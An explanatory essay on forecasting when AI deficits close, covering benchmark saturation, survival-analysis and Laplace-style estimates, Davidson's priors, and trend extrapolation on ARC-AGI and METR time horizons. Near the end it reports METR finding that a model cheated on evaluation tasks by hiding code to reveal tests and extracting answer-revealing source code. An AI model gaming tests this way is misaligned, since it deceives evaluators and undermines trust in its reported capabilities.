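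The later scores are much higher. On the original set, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports between 86.1% and 87.5% for three of DeepSeek's base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the harder set, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* reports 74.4% for a 2026 model small enough to run on a good workstation, and 19.3% for its predecessor. Google does not state how it averaged the tasks, so the 74.4% may not be comparable with the 44.8%. The two Gemma models are similar in size, with 31 and 27 billion parameters, but only the newer one was run in a mode where it reasons at length before answering. Its gain therefore has little to do with size and looks more like the result of modest research.

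### Why 29 saturated benchmarks are not 29 solved problems

The largest count comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which examined 60 tests of language models and found that 29 were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. The paper counts a test as saturated when it no longer distinguishes the top models from one another. This has little to do with whether the models have mastered the test, so 48% (29 of 60) is not a reliable base rate for mastery.

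To calculate their saturation index, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, which measures how much of it could be chance. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the result of that division, so it is 1 when the top five models are level and near 0 when they are far apart. They call a test highly saturated from 0.7 and very highly saturated from 0.9. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20.

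Suppose the best model gets 40% on such a test and the fifth-best gets 38%. The standard error is about 15 percentage points, so R is 0.13 and the index is 0.98. By this measure the test is very highly saturated, even though every model gets most of the questions wrong. If the best model instead gets 99% and the fifth-best gets 70%, the index drops below 0.001, and the test counts as not saturated at all, although one model has mastered it. Akhtar and colleagues call it "stagnation" when top models are stuck together well below the ceiling, and concede that this is often hard to distinguish from saturation. They class BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, but *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* proposes a replacement for it because models had nearly run out of room to improve.

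The 60 tests are not a cohort either, since most had appeared in at least five reports by AI companies and had a current leaderboard. A test that models solved so fast that people lost interest would be missing, and so would one so hard that no company published its score. This may explain why only 54.5% of tests more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. If the younger tests kept saturating at the same pace, at least three quarters would be saturated after five years. Either the tests that remain unsaturated after their first years are much harder, or people stop keeping leaderboards for old tests that models have solved.

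Other evidence suggests that AI's deficits close faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to challenge models for years become saturated within months. The ARC-AGI tests ask a system to work out the rule behind unfamiliar puzzles or games, and their makers pick problems that are easy for people and hard for AI. OpenAI's o3 passed 85% on the 2019 version in December 2024, using an enormous amount of computing per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that, as of July, the model had scored 97.5% on the 2019 version, 90.4% on the 2025 version and 30.16% on the 2026 version. Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the 2026 version with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software in which a model runs during a test) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own way of managing the context.

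### Deficits that have lasted

Some well-known deficits have outlived several generations of systems. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a network mislabel it. Pictures altered this way are called adversarial examples. In 2024 Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the best accuracy on a standard set of small altered pictures by three points, to 74%. People score about 90% on such pictures, and the networks are nearly perfect on unaltered ones. The weakness extends beyond pictures. In 2023 the amateur player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a Go program far stronger than any human champion, using a strategy that another program had found for confusing it. Adversarial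 examples are still an open problem in 2026.

Hallucination, in which a model presents something false or invented as fact, has also lasted. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied systems that described objects that were not in the picture. Chatbots in 2026 hallucinate less often than those of 2023, but a lawyer who files a brief without checking the citations still takes a risk. The problem persists partly because developers have tended to reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Prompt injection, in which a model takes instructions from text it was only meant to read, got worse with scale in McKenzie and colleagues' tests and is also unsolved.

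Driving is harder to classify. In 2026 people in several American cities can hail a taxi with no driver, though many forecasters had expected this to happen years earlier. The remaining deficit is in rare situations. In December 2025 Waymo, which runs most of these taxis, announced a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Later that month a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The deficit has closed if the test is an ordinary trip within a mapped area, but not if the car must cope with whatever a competent human driver would.

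To close any of these deficits, a system has to avoid nearly all failures, including ones that an opponent is looking for or that come up once in a million miles. Most of the deficits that closed quickly required only a good average score on a fixed list of questions. A forecaster should therefore compare a new deficit with old ones that demanded about the same reliability. By that standard, learning to play an unfamiliar game looks more like the quick cases, and learning a surgeon's job looks more like driving.

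### Fifteen cases

The table combines cases from these groups with some from earlier sections. A year in brackets after "open" is the year of the last published result, if that was before 2026. Such a case is censored at that year, since it may have closed afterwards.

| Deficit | Named | Closed or still open | Route | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd sentences | 2011 | 2019 | Scaling, special training | Kocijan and colleagues |
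| Pictures altered to fool a network | 2013 | Open | | Szegedy and colleagues; Bartoldson and colleagues |
| Driving in rare situations | 2010s | Open | | Waymo's recall |
| Hallucination | 2018 | Open | | Rohrbach and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI, 2019 version | 2019 | 2024 at very high cost, 2026 at the latest | Modest research | ARC Prize |
| Marcus's fifteen prompts | 2020 | 2023 | Scaling, training to follow instructions | Alexander |
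| BIG-Bench Hard | 2022 | 17 of 23 tasks in 2022, average above 90% by 2025 | Scaffolding, then scaling and modest research | Suzgun and colleagues; *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* |
| Five image prompts | 2022 | 2025 | Modest research | Alexander |
| Compositionality in images, any new prompt | 2022 | Open (2025) | | Marcus |
| Modus tollens | 2022 | 2022 with written reasoning, 2023 without | Scaffolding, then scaling | Wei and colleagues; McKenzie and colleagues |
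| Judging a bet by its odds | 2022 | 2023 | Scaling | McKenzie and colleagues |
| Choosing a helpful fact | 2022 | 2023 | Scaling | McKenzie and colleagues |
| New endings for famous quotations | 2022 | Open (2023) | | McKenzie and colleagues |
| Prompt injection | 2022 | Open | | McKenzie and colleagues |
| ARC-AGI, 2026 version | 2026 | 2026 with one harness, open with another | Scaffolding | ARC Prize |

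Eight of the fifteen deficits have closed, six are open, and the status of one depends on the harness. The explanations of how they closed are partly guesswork. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in size, data and later training, and OpenAI has published little about any of them, so the label "scaling" may overstate the role of size.

The rows are also less independent than they look, because GPT-4 alone accounts for the 2023 results in four of them. If OpenAI had released it two years later, those four deficits might have lasted much longer. The eight closings are therefore weaker evidence than eight separate discoveries would be, and the next big model could again close several deficits at once, or close none.

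### Which way the record leans

People remember the deficits that AI has overcome better than the ones that remain. Somebody who wins a bet about AI progress writes a triumphant blog post, which often draws a reply, but few people write about the fact that networks still mislabel altered pictures after twelve years. A forecaster who relies on published accounts will therefore overcount the deficits that have been overcome and expect the next success too soon.

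Critics also tend to name easy examples. They want a short one that any reader can see is absurd, so they choose a total of five trophies over, say, a subtle error in a forty-page contract. Failures like that are often the first to disappear. Marcus and Davis had little choice, since OpenAI never gave them proper access to GPT-3 and they could try only about 150 prompts through access that someone lent them informally. Once an example is famous, developers may also work on it directly, or train on many similar problems, as the winners of the Winograd challenge did. For these reasons, the examples are solved sooner than the general deficits they stand for.

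Cases that stay open tend to drop out of the record because researchers move on to newer tests and companies leave out unfavorable scores. The five inverse-scaling tasks without a GPT-4 result could be solved or unsolved. Excluding them gives four closed out of six, but the true count could be anything from four to nine out of eleven. It is safer to calculate the share twice, counting the missing cases first as all open and then as all closed.

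A list of what AI cannot do today is biased the other way, toward long-lasting deficits, just as someone who visits a hospital on a random day will mostly meet patients with long stays. If critics name equal numbers of deficits that last one year and ten years, a list drawn up on a random date will contain about ten long ones for every short one. People who think AI is stuck usually argue from such lists, while people who expect fast progress usually argue from solved cases, so each side can believe that the evidence overwhelmingly supports it.

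A random sample from an old list would avoid most of these problems, and the material for one exists. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14,648 papers on the limitations of language models, out of about 250,000 searched, published between 2022 and early 2025. Reasoning was the most common subject, followed by generalisation, hallucination, bias and security. The survey did not track which limitations later models overcame, but someone could pick 50 of the 2022 papers at random, rerun their tests on the best current models, and report all 50 results. The sample would still lean towards failures that academics can measure easily, and the tests would need fresh questions of the same kind because some of the old ones will have leaked into training data. Even so, 50 randomly chosen cases would be better evidence than the fifteen in the table, which come from contests, disputes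 and benchmarks that happened to attract attention.

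## Turning the record into a probability over time

The simplest thing to do with a record is to count. GPT-4 passed all fifteen of Marcus's prompts, which is 100%, but it would be rash to call the next such prompt a certainty. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a correction two centuries ago. If *s* out of *n* cases have closed, the chance that the next one closes is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

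The formula follows from assuming, before looking at any cases, that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. In effect, it adds two imaginary cases to the record, one closed and one open. An alternative formula, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds only half a case of each kind.

| Class | Plain share | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's prompts, 15 of 15 | 100% | 94% | 97% |
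| BIG-Bench Hard with written reasoning, 17 of 23 | 74% | 72% | 73% |
| Inverse-scaling tasks, 7 of 11 | 64% | 62% | 63% |
| The same tasks, 4 of 11 | 36% | 38% | 38% |

The third row counts all seven of PaLM's improvements as closings, which is too generous. The last row counts the three disputed ones as still open.

Changing the formula moves the estimate by at most six percentage points, while changing the reference class moves it by up to 64. A forecaster's time is therefore better spent deciding which past deficits resemble the new one than choosing a formula.

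These percentages describe the change from one generation of models to a later one, and generations vary in length, so they aren't chances per year. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. A 62% chance spread over three years is about 27% a year, but if the next generation takes only a year, it is 62% a year. To get a curve over time, the forecaster needs to know how long each deficit lasted.

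### Including the deficits that are still open

Suppose a record contains ten deficits. Five closed 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 years after somebody named them. The other five are still open after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 years.

The five closed deficits lasted 2.4 years on average, but that average excludes the five that are still open. Five of the ten have closed within five years, but 50% is not yet the five-year closure rate, because two of the open deficits are only two and four years old and may still close before they are five.

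Medical researchers deal with this with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For each year in which a case closed, they take the cases that were still open and under observation and work out what share stayed open. Then they multiply these shares together.

| Year | Open and under observation | Closed | Share that stayed open | Still open overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
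| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 44% |

Each case counts only for the years in which it has been observed. The open deficit that is two years old counts in years 1 and 2 and then drops out, because its year 3 outcome is not yet known. The four-year-old one drops out before year 5. An estimated 56% of such deficits close within five years, but with only ten cases the standard error is about 17 percentage points.

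The method assumes that the cases that drop out are like those that remain. This would be false if researchers tended to stop testing a deficit once it looked hopeless or nearly solved. If a forecaster adds a deficit to the record because it is still open after eight years, it should count only from year 8 onwards, because it would not have been added if it had closed earlier.

The same calculation works on the fifteen real cases from the previous section, treating driving as ten years old. It leaves out the 2026 version of ARC-AGI, whose status depends on the harness. The share still open is 79% after one year, 55% after three, 44% after five and 33% after eight. This first curve is rough because the cases were not a cohort and four of the results depend on when OpenAI happened to release GPT-4.

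### A single rate for every year

A shortcut is to assume that the hazard rate never changes. The ten invented deficits were open for 44 years in total, adding up the time for each, and five closed. That is 5/44, or about 11% a year. Since a deficit can close at any moment, the chance that it closes within four years is

1 − *e*^(−4 × 5/44) ≈ 37%.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance that a deficit closes within four years is 42%. The real cases had eight closings in about 64 deficit-years, a rate of 12.5% a year, which implies a 39% chance of closing within four years.

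But that average combines two groups with very different records. Four of the real deficits (altered pictures, driving in rare situations, hallucination and prompt injection) require a system to avoid nearly all failures. They have been open for a combined total of about 35 years, and none has closed. The other ten had eight closings in a combined 29 years, or 28% a year, which gives a deficit a 67% chance of closing within four years. If the true rate for the first four were as high as 8.6% a year, the chance that none would close in 35 years would be only one in twenty. At that rate, a deficit would have a 29% chance of closing within four years.

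So a forecaster's estimate might be 67% or less than 29%, depending on which group the new deficit belongs to. The real difference may be smaller, because once you know which cases are open and which are closed, you can easily find a feature that separates them.

### Why a twelve-year-old deficit is harder than a new one

A deficit's chance of closing in a given year probably depends on its age. With a constant hazard rate, age would make no difference, as with a radioactive atom, which is no more likely to decay this year for having lasted a century. In the invented record, there were three closings in the first 18 deficit-years (those within two years of the naming), two in the next 15, and none in the last 11. Chance could explain the drop, since 11 deficit-years without a closing would happen 29% of the time at the average rate, but there is also a general reason to expect a drop.

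Suppose critics name 100 deficits. Half are easy and have a 50% chance of closing each year, and half are hard and have a 5% chance. In the first year, the average chance is 27.5%. After five years, fewer than two of the easy ones and about 39 of the hard ones are still open, and their average chance is under 7%. The average falls because nearly all the easy ones have closed, even though no deficit has become harder.

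The philosopher Toby Ord calls this winnowing, and explains in *The Lindy Effect* (2023) that it also applies to a single case whose rate nobody knows. Each year that a deficit stays open is evidence that it was always hard to close, so the estimated hazard rate should fall even if the true rate is constant. Applying the average rate for new deficits to one that has been open for twelve years therefore makes the predicted closing date too early.

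### When only the age is known

Sometimes there is no useful record, and all a forecaster knows is that a deficit has been open for *t* years. Laplace's rule still gives an answer if each year counts as a case. After *t* years without a closing, the chance that the deficit stays open for another year is (*t* + 1)/(*t* + 2), for the year after that it is (*t* + 2)/(*t* + 3), and so on. When you multiply these fractions, almost everything cancels, and the chance of closing within *s* years is *s*/(*s* + *t* + 1). Using months or days instead of years makes the extra 1 negligible, which leaves

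P(closes within *s* years) = *s* / (*s* + *t*).

Under Lindy's law, a deficit that has lasted six years has an even chance of lasting at least another six, and a one-in-four chance of closing within two.

The physicist Richard Gott reached the same formula in another way. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that you are in the first half, in which case it will last at least as long as it already has. Scott Alexander gives the example of a geyser in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If a sign says the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, it would be a strange coincidence for you to have walked past in the last hour of such a long wait. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

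Gott tested his method on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% confidence ranges. Ord reports this as a considerable success, but the ranges were very wide. Gott predicted that a play that had run for a year would last between nine more days and 39 more years.

### Alexander's nine years

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander applies the rule to the argument that AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer was then nine years old, so he gives a 3/(3 + 9) = 25% chance of another advance as large within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. He points out that people who expect language models to reach AGI without a new paradigm tend to think it will take about that long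 too.

The arithmetic is right, and he is right that needing a paradigm shift doesn't by itself put AGI decades away. But his 25% is the chance of *some* advance as large as the transformer, and the next one might make AI much cheaper to run without improving continual learning. If the rule is right about paradigm shifts at all, the chance that one supplies a particular missing ability within three years must be lower than 25%.

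Readers of Astral Codex Ten doubted the rule that the wait for the next breakthrough will be about as long as the time since the last one. One said that in 2018 the rule would have predicted a new paradigm in about a year. Alexander's list of landmarks includes nothing as large after the transformer. Another said that in 2007, forty years after the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network), the rule would have predicted another forty-year wait. Deep learning arrived three years later. Alexander replied that he would give more weight to recent breakthroughs, because the pace may have changed.

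Misses like these are built into the rule, because its middle estimate is too short during the first half of any wait and too long during the second. Ord shows that it will therefore be too high as often as too low for anything, including human lives. It would give a five-year-old an even chance of dying by ten, and an eighty-year-old an even chance of reaching 160. Having errors that balance out on average doesn't help much when someone has to make a single forecast. Ord thinks the rule can be a good starting point for someone who knows only the age, but that it may do worse than other methods as more information comes in.

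The choice of event matters as much as the date. Alexander's list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, and one reader inferred that an advance like deep learning takes forty to fifty years. Another replied that the list leaves out backpropagation, the method for training networks of many layers, which spread in the 1980s. Somebody who thinks AGI needs analogue hardware like the brain's might count from the first digital computers, which appeared about eighty years ago. The chance would then reach 25% in 27 years.

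Continual learning has the same problem. At the end of 2026, the deficit is 37 years old if counted from the 1989 work on catastrophic forgetting, and about a year and a half old if counted from Patel's essay. The rule gives a 10% chance that it closes within four years using the first date, and 73% using the second. For a deficit named this morning, the rule makes it practically certain to close within a year, which is absurd.

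A different objection is that the years are not alike. Far more people work on AI now than in 2017, and Alexander thinks this more than makes up for the easy discoveries having already been made. He therefore treats the rule's waiting time as an upper bound. By Ord's mathematics, if the hazard rate has risen in proportion to the time since the transformer, but nobody knows how steeply, the chance of the gap closing within three years is 1 − (9/12)², or 44%, instead of 25%. If the rate grows exponentially, the rule fails altogether, and a long wait eventually stops being a reason to expect a longer one. Human death rates rise roughly exponentially in later life, which is why the rule is so bad at predicting how much longer eighty-year-olds will live.

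### Counting effort instead of years

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, builds growing effort into the calculation. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year they learn only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

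Davidson starts with Laplace's rule. After 64 years of failure up to 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI in the next 16 years. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Treating each month as a trial, instead of each year, raises the 91% to 99% with no change in the facts.

The trouble is the 50%. Davidson replaces it with a chance of 1/*N* for the first trial, and chooses *N* by looking at comparable projects. If he keeps the rest of Laplace's reasoning, the chance of success in the next *s* trials after *t* failures works out as

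*s* / (*s* + *t* + *N* − 1).

This is the age rule with *N* − 1 extra failures added at the start to represent what people knew about the difficulty before anyone tried. It gives a project an even chance of success within its first *N* − 1 trials.

Davidson lists eleven ambitious technologies and scientific goals that researchers eventually achieved, with a median time of 75 years, and adjusts for the failures the list leaves out. He also uses notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. He settles on 1 in 300 for AGI, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and calls all the arguments behind these numbers fairly weak. With *N* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

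A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the method, objects that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI. Davidson can avoid most of this difficulty with his suggestion to set the chance of success over a longer period, such as 10% in the first twenty years, and work backwards to the chance per trial. It then makes little difference whether a trial is a month or a year.

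The probability depends heavily on whether each trial is a unit of time. Davidson tries three versions, and the table gives his chance of AGI by 2036 for each.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run so far | 2% | 15% | 22% |

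For research, he first sets the numbers so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year would get the same answer as with calendar years. AI was growing at about 11%, so each year contained more trials, and the chance of success doubled. Training compute was growing even faster. With compute as the measure, the chance is 11% if the largest training run of 2036 costs $100 million and 20% if it costs $100 billion. Part of the increase arises because half the weight in the compute estimate goes to versions that start counting much later than 1956 and so include fewer past failures.

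Davidson's version of Laplace's rule counts percentage increases in total research effort as trials, which assumes that each doubling of the total gives about the same chance of success. This fits the evidence that ideas in most fields become harder to find. Counting researcher-years instead assumes that the millionth is as likely to succeed as the tenth. Under Laplace's original rule, that count gives a 71% chance of AGI by 2036, because a fast-growing field does much of its work in the most recent years. In Davidson's version, steady exponential growth produces the same number of trials every year, so growth in AI research is a reason to expect faster progress than a count of calendar years would imply only if it exceeds growth in the projects used for comparison.

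A comment on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes a more radical claim about growth, that we should expect AI soon. If the number of people who wonder when AI will arrive grows exponentially, then half of all those who ever wonder do so within one doubling time of its arrival. But interest in AI was also growing in the 1960s, and people who reasoned this way then would have wrongly expected AI within a few years.

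Davidson averages his versions to get about 8% by 2036, though other plausible choices give from 1% to 18%. He deliberately ignores how capable AI systems have become, so these figures are only a starting point for a forecast. The method is more useful for a particular deficit, which can be compared with better cases than conjectures and old technologies. After about five years, fewer than half of the real deficits in the record were still open. Replacing *N* − 1 with 5 gives *s*/(*s* + *t* + 5), which accounts for both the record and the deficit's age.

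| Chance of closing within the next four years | Open for 1 year | Open for 5 years | Open for 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 12.5% a year | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Age alone | 80% | 44% | 25% |
| Age and record | 40% | 29% | 19% |

For continual learning, the two starting dates give 9% and 38%, compared with 10% and 73% from age alone. The later date, which gives 38%, matches the record better, because most of the old deficits in the record also date from a particular test or article, not from when researchers first noticed the general problem. But that estimate treats continual learning as typical of the record. If learning a job is more like driving than like finishing a sentence about two trophies, adding 5 years to the age is too little. Adding 20 lowers the chance within four years to 16%.

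The estimate needs only a small correction for growth in AI research, because the field was already growing fast when the old deficits closed. If a forecaster expects research to grow by the same proportion in the next four years as it did in six earlier years, the probability rises from 38% to 6/(6 + 1.5 + 5), or 48%.

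## Extrapolating a measured trend

The estimates so far use only a deficit's age and the fate of others like it. If somebody has measured the missing ability at several dates, a forecaster can also extend those measurements to the threshold. This works under four conditions:

1. The score measures the deficit itself, or something that has to improve along with it.
2. The best systems are off the floor, meaning that they succeed often enough for luck not to decide their score.
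3. They are also well below the ceiling, where only the hardest or faulty questions remain.
4. The test, the harness, the budget and the number of attempts stay the same from one measurement to the next.

Continual learning is hard to forecast this way. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% for long-term memory storage under the ten-part definition of AGI described earlier, so a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate from those scores.

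### The logistic curve

Suppose the best score on a test is 50% this year and 70% next year. A straight line through these points reaches 110% two years later, but a logistic curve never exceeds 100%. It is shaped like a stretched S, rising slowly near 0%, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%. Scores would follow this curve if AI improved steadily and most of the questions were moderately hard, with a few very easy and a few very hard.

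The calculation is simplest with log-odds. If *p* is the score, the odds of a correct answer are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

L = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Scores of 10% and 1% have log-odds of −2.2 and −4.6. A logistic curve becomes a straight line on this scale, so the forecaster converts the scores to log-odds, extends the line, and converts the resulting log-odds *L* back to a score with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*L*)). In the example, the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.85 in a year. After two more years at that rate, they reach 2.54, or a score of 93%.

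On a log-odds scale, the step from 90% to 99% is as large as the step from 50% to about 92%. A forecaster who sets the threshold at 99% will therefore get a much later date than one who sets it at 90%.

### ARC-AGI-2, from 3% to 92.5%

The best score on ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of the puzzles mentioned earlier, rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July 2026. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 about two points lower that month, so the July figure does not depend on one unusual system.

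In May 2025 the scores were too low to show a trend. IntuitionLabs, which compiles such results, notes that no system on the public leaderboards had passed 5% early that year. The public version of the test has 120 puzzles, so a score of 3% means solving three or four. Suppose one system solves two puzzles and another, three months later, solves four. A logistic line through these scores reaches 23% after nine more months. If the systems had solved one and five, it would reach 86%, and if they had solved three each, it would stay at 2.5%. A couple of lucky guesses can therefore change the forecast by tens of percentage points.

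Later in the year, a forecaster could have drawn a trend line, and the table shows what that line would have predicted. The two extra scores, both listed by IntuitionLabs, are for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which it released in December.

| Line drawn through | Forecast for February 2026 | Forecast for July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (May) and 17.6% (November) | 36% | 74% |
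| 3% (May) and 54.2% (December) | 77% | 98% |
| 3% (May) and 84.6% (February) | | 99% |
| Actual best score | 84.6% | 92.5% |

The November line rose far too slowly and the February line too fast. The last forecast was 99% and the actual score was 92.5%, a gap of only 6.5 percentage points, but the forecast implied one wrong answer in a hundred and there were seven or eight. Between February and July the log-odds rose at less than a third of their earlier pace.

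A ceiling may explain this. If 5% of the puzzles were faulty or had ambiguous answers, even a perfect system would score only 95%, and the forecast for July would drop from 99% to about 94%. But ARC Prize checked that at least two ordinary people had solved each puzzle, so few can be impossible. Inconsistency seems to matter more, because Claude Opus 5 failed far more of the 120 public puzzles at just one of the two settings ARC Prize tried than at both.

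The series also breaks the fourth condition, because the systems changed in kind. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's contest, gives 24% as the best result among entrants, who had to work within a small computing budget. It also describes the spread of "refinement loops", in which software has a model propose a solution, checks it against the examples, and sends it back for revision. In December 2025, a start-up called Poetiq reached 54% by using such a loop with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro scored about the same without one. A line through the best score at each date therefore combines gains from better models with gains from better use of models. It can still fairly forecast the best available system's score, provided that both kinds of improvement continue.

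### What a score near zero can hide

ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, puts a system into an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the system has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Anyone who extended the trend in May would have predicted a score below 1% for September.

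Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 about 30% in late July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a "step-function change".

A sudden rise of this kind doesn't require a sudden improvement in the underlying skill. If winning a game takes ten correct decisions in a row, a system that gets each decision right 60% of the time wins 0.6% of its games, since 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006. At 80% it wins 11%, and at 95% it wins 60%. Wins alone would show no ability, then a little, then a sudden jump, but the accuracy of individual decisions would have given a forecaster a trend to extend from the start. Forecasters should therefore look for a measure of partial success before concluding that a deficit shows no progress.

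Scores on the 2019 version followed a similar pattern. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, noted in a comment quoted by Willison (2024) that the best score took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024. A score of 0% has no finite log-odds, so the GPT-3 result can't serve as the starting point of a log-odds trend line.

Once scores on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from near zero, the logistic line predicted them well. Drawn through 0.5% in March and 30% in late July, it predicts 66% for early September, close to the actual 62.7%. Some of that accuracy is luck, because the test conditions varied. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new standard prompt that lets the model carry notes forward from one action to the next, and ARC Prize did not retest six earlier models with it. The Decoder reports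 that OpenAI disputed GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning was allowed, and it was lower with a little reasoning than with none.

Test designers can reduce the problems at both ends of a test's range by including tasks of very different difficulty. In a podcast from the research organisation Epoch AI, Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, a test in which an AI must rebuild an existing program by reading its documentation and trying it out, without seeing its code. The programs range from tiny utilities to some with about 100,000 lines, so weak models can do some of them and strong models still fail others. Even so, models could already do many of the tasks before MirrorCode was released.

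### Time horizons at 50% and at 80%

The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. Unlike a percentage score, which must level off as it nears 100%, a horizon has no upper limit and can keep doubling.

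Measuring the horizon at 50% success is a choice, and a lenient one for many jobs. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. The longer time is about 5.5 times the shorter, or roughly two and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, a model that completes two-hour tasks 80% of the time arrives about ten months after one that completes them 50% of the time. Extending the success curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute and a delay of more than two and a half years. That delay is only an illustration, since a few faulty tasks would keep any model below 99%.

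So far the trend has continued. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays press accounts that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. He adds that no model did as well as people on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer. Estimating when AI will overcome a deficit in judgement would therefore need a different trend line.

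The measurements are also getting harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and on another it extracted source code that gave away the answer. The model can be below the trend or above it, depending on whether such runs count as failures or successes.

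### Real research tasks at OpenAI

In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam concluded from OpenAI's data that its 80% horizon on real research tasks had stayed flat through July. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November, includes newer data that show some growth between June and October, though much slower than METR's trend would imply. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

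Part of that gap comes from METR's unit of time, which is the hours a generally skilled programmer would need. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast. Dividing 33 by ten leaves a factor of 3.3, which is less than two doublings. But this difference in speed would explain only a constant gap, and Naam's main point is that the gap is growing.

OpenAI's success rates on long tasks seem to be changing much faster. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports them for March and for OpenAI's latest data, which run to October. The table adds the horizons calculated from a logistic curve through each pair of rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

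| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Success rates on long tasks rose a great deal, while the 80% horizon, which depends on short tasks, hardly moved. These two measures of the same data lead to very different forecasts of when OpenAI's agents will complete 80% of the tasks that take 4–8 hours. Extending the success rate on those tasks gives September 2027, while extending the 80% horizon until it reaches 5.7 hours gives the middle of 2033.

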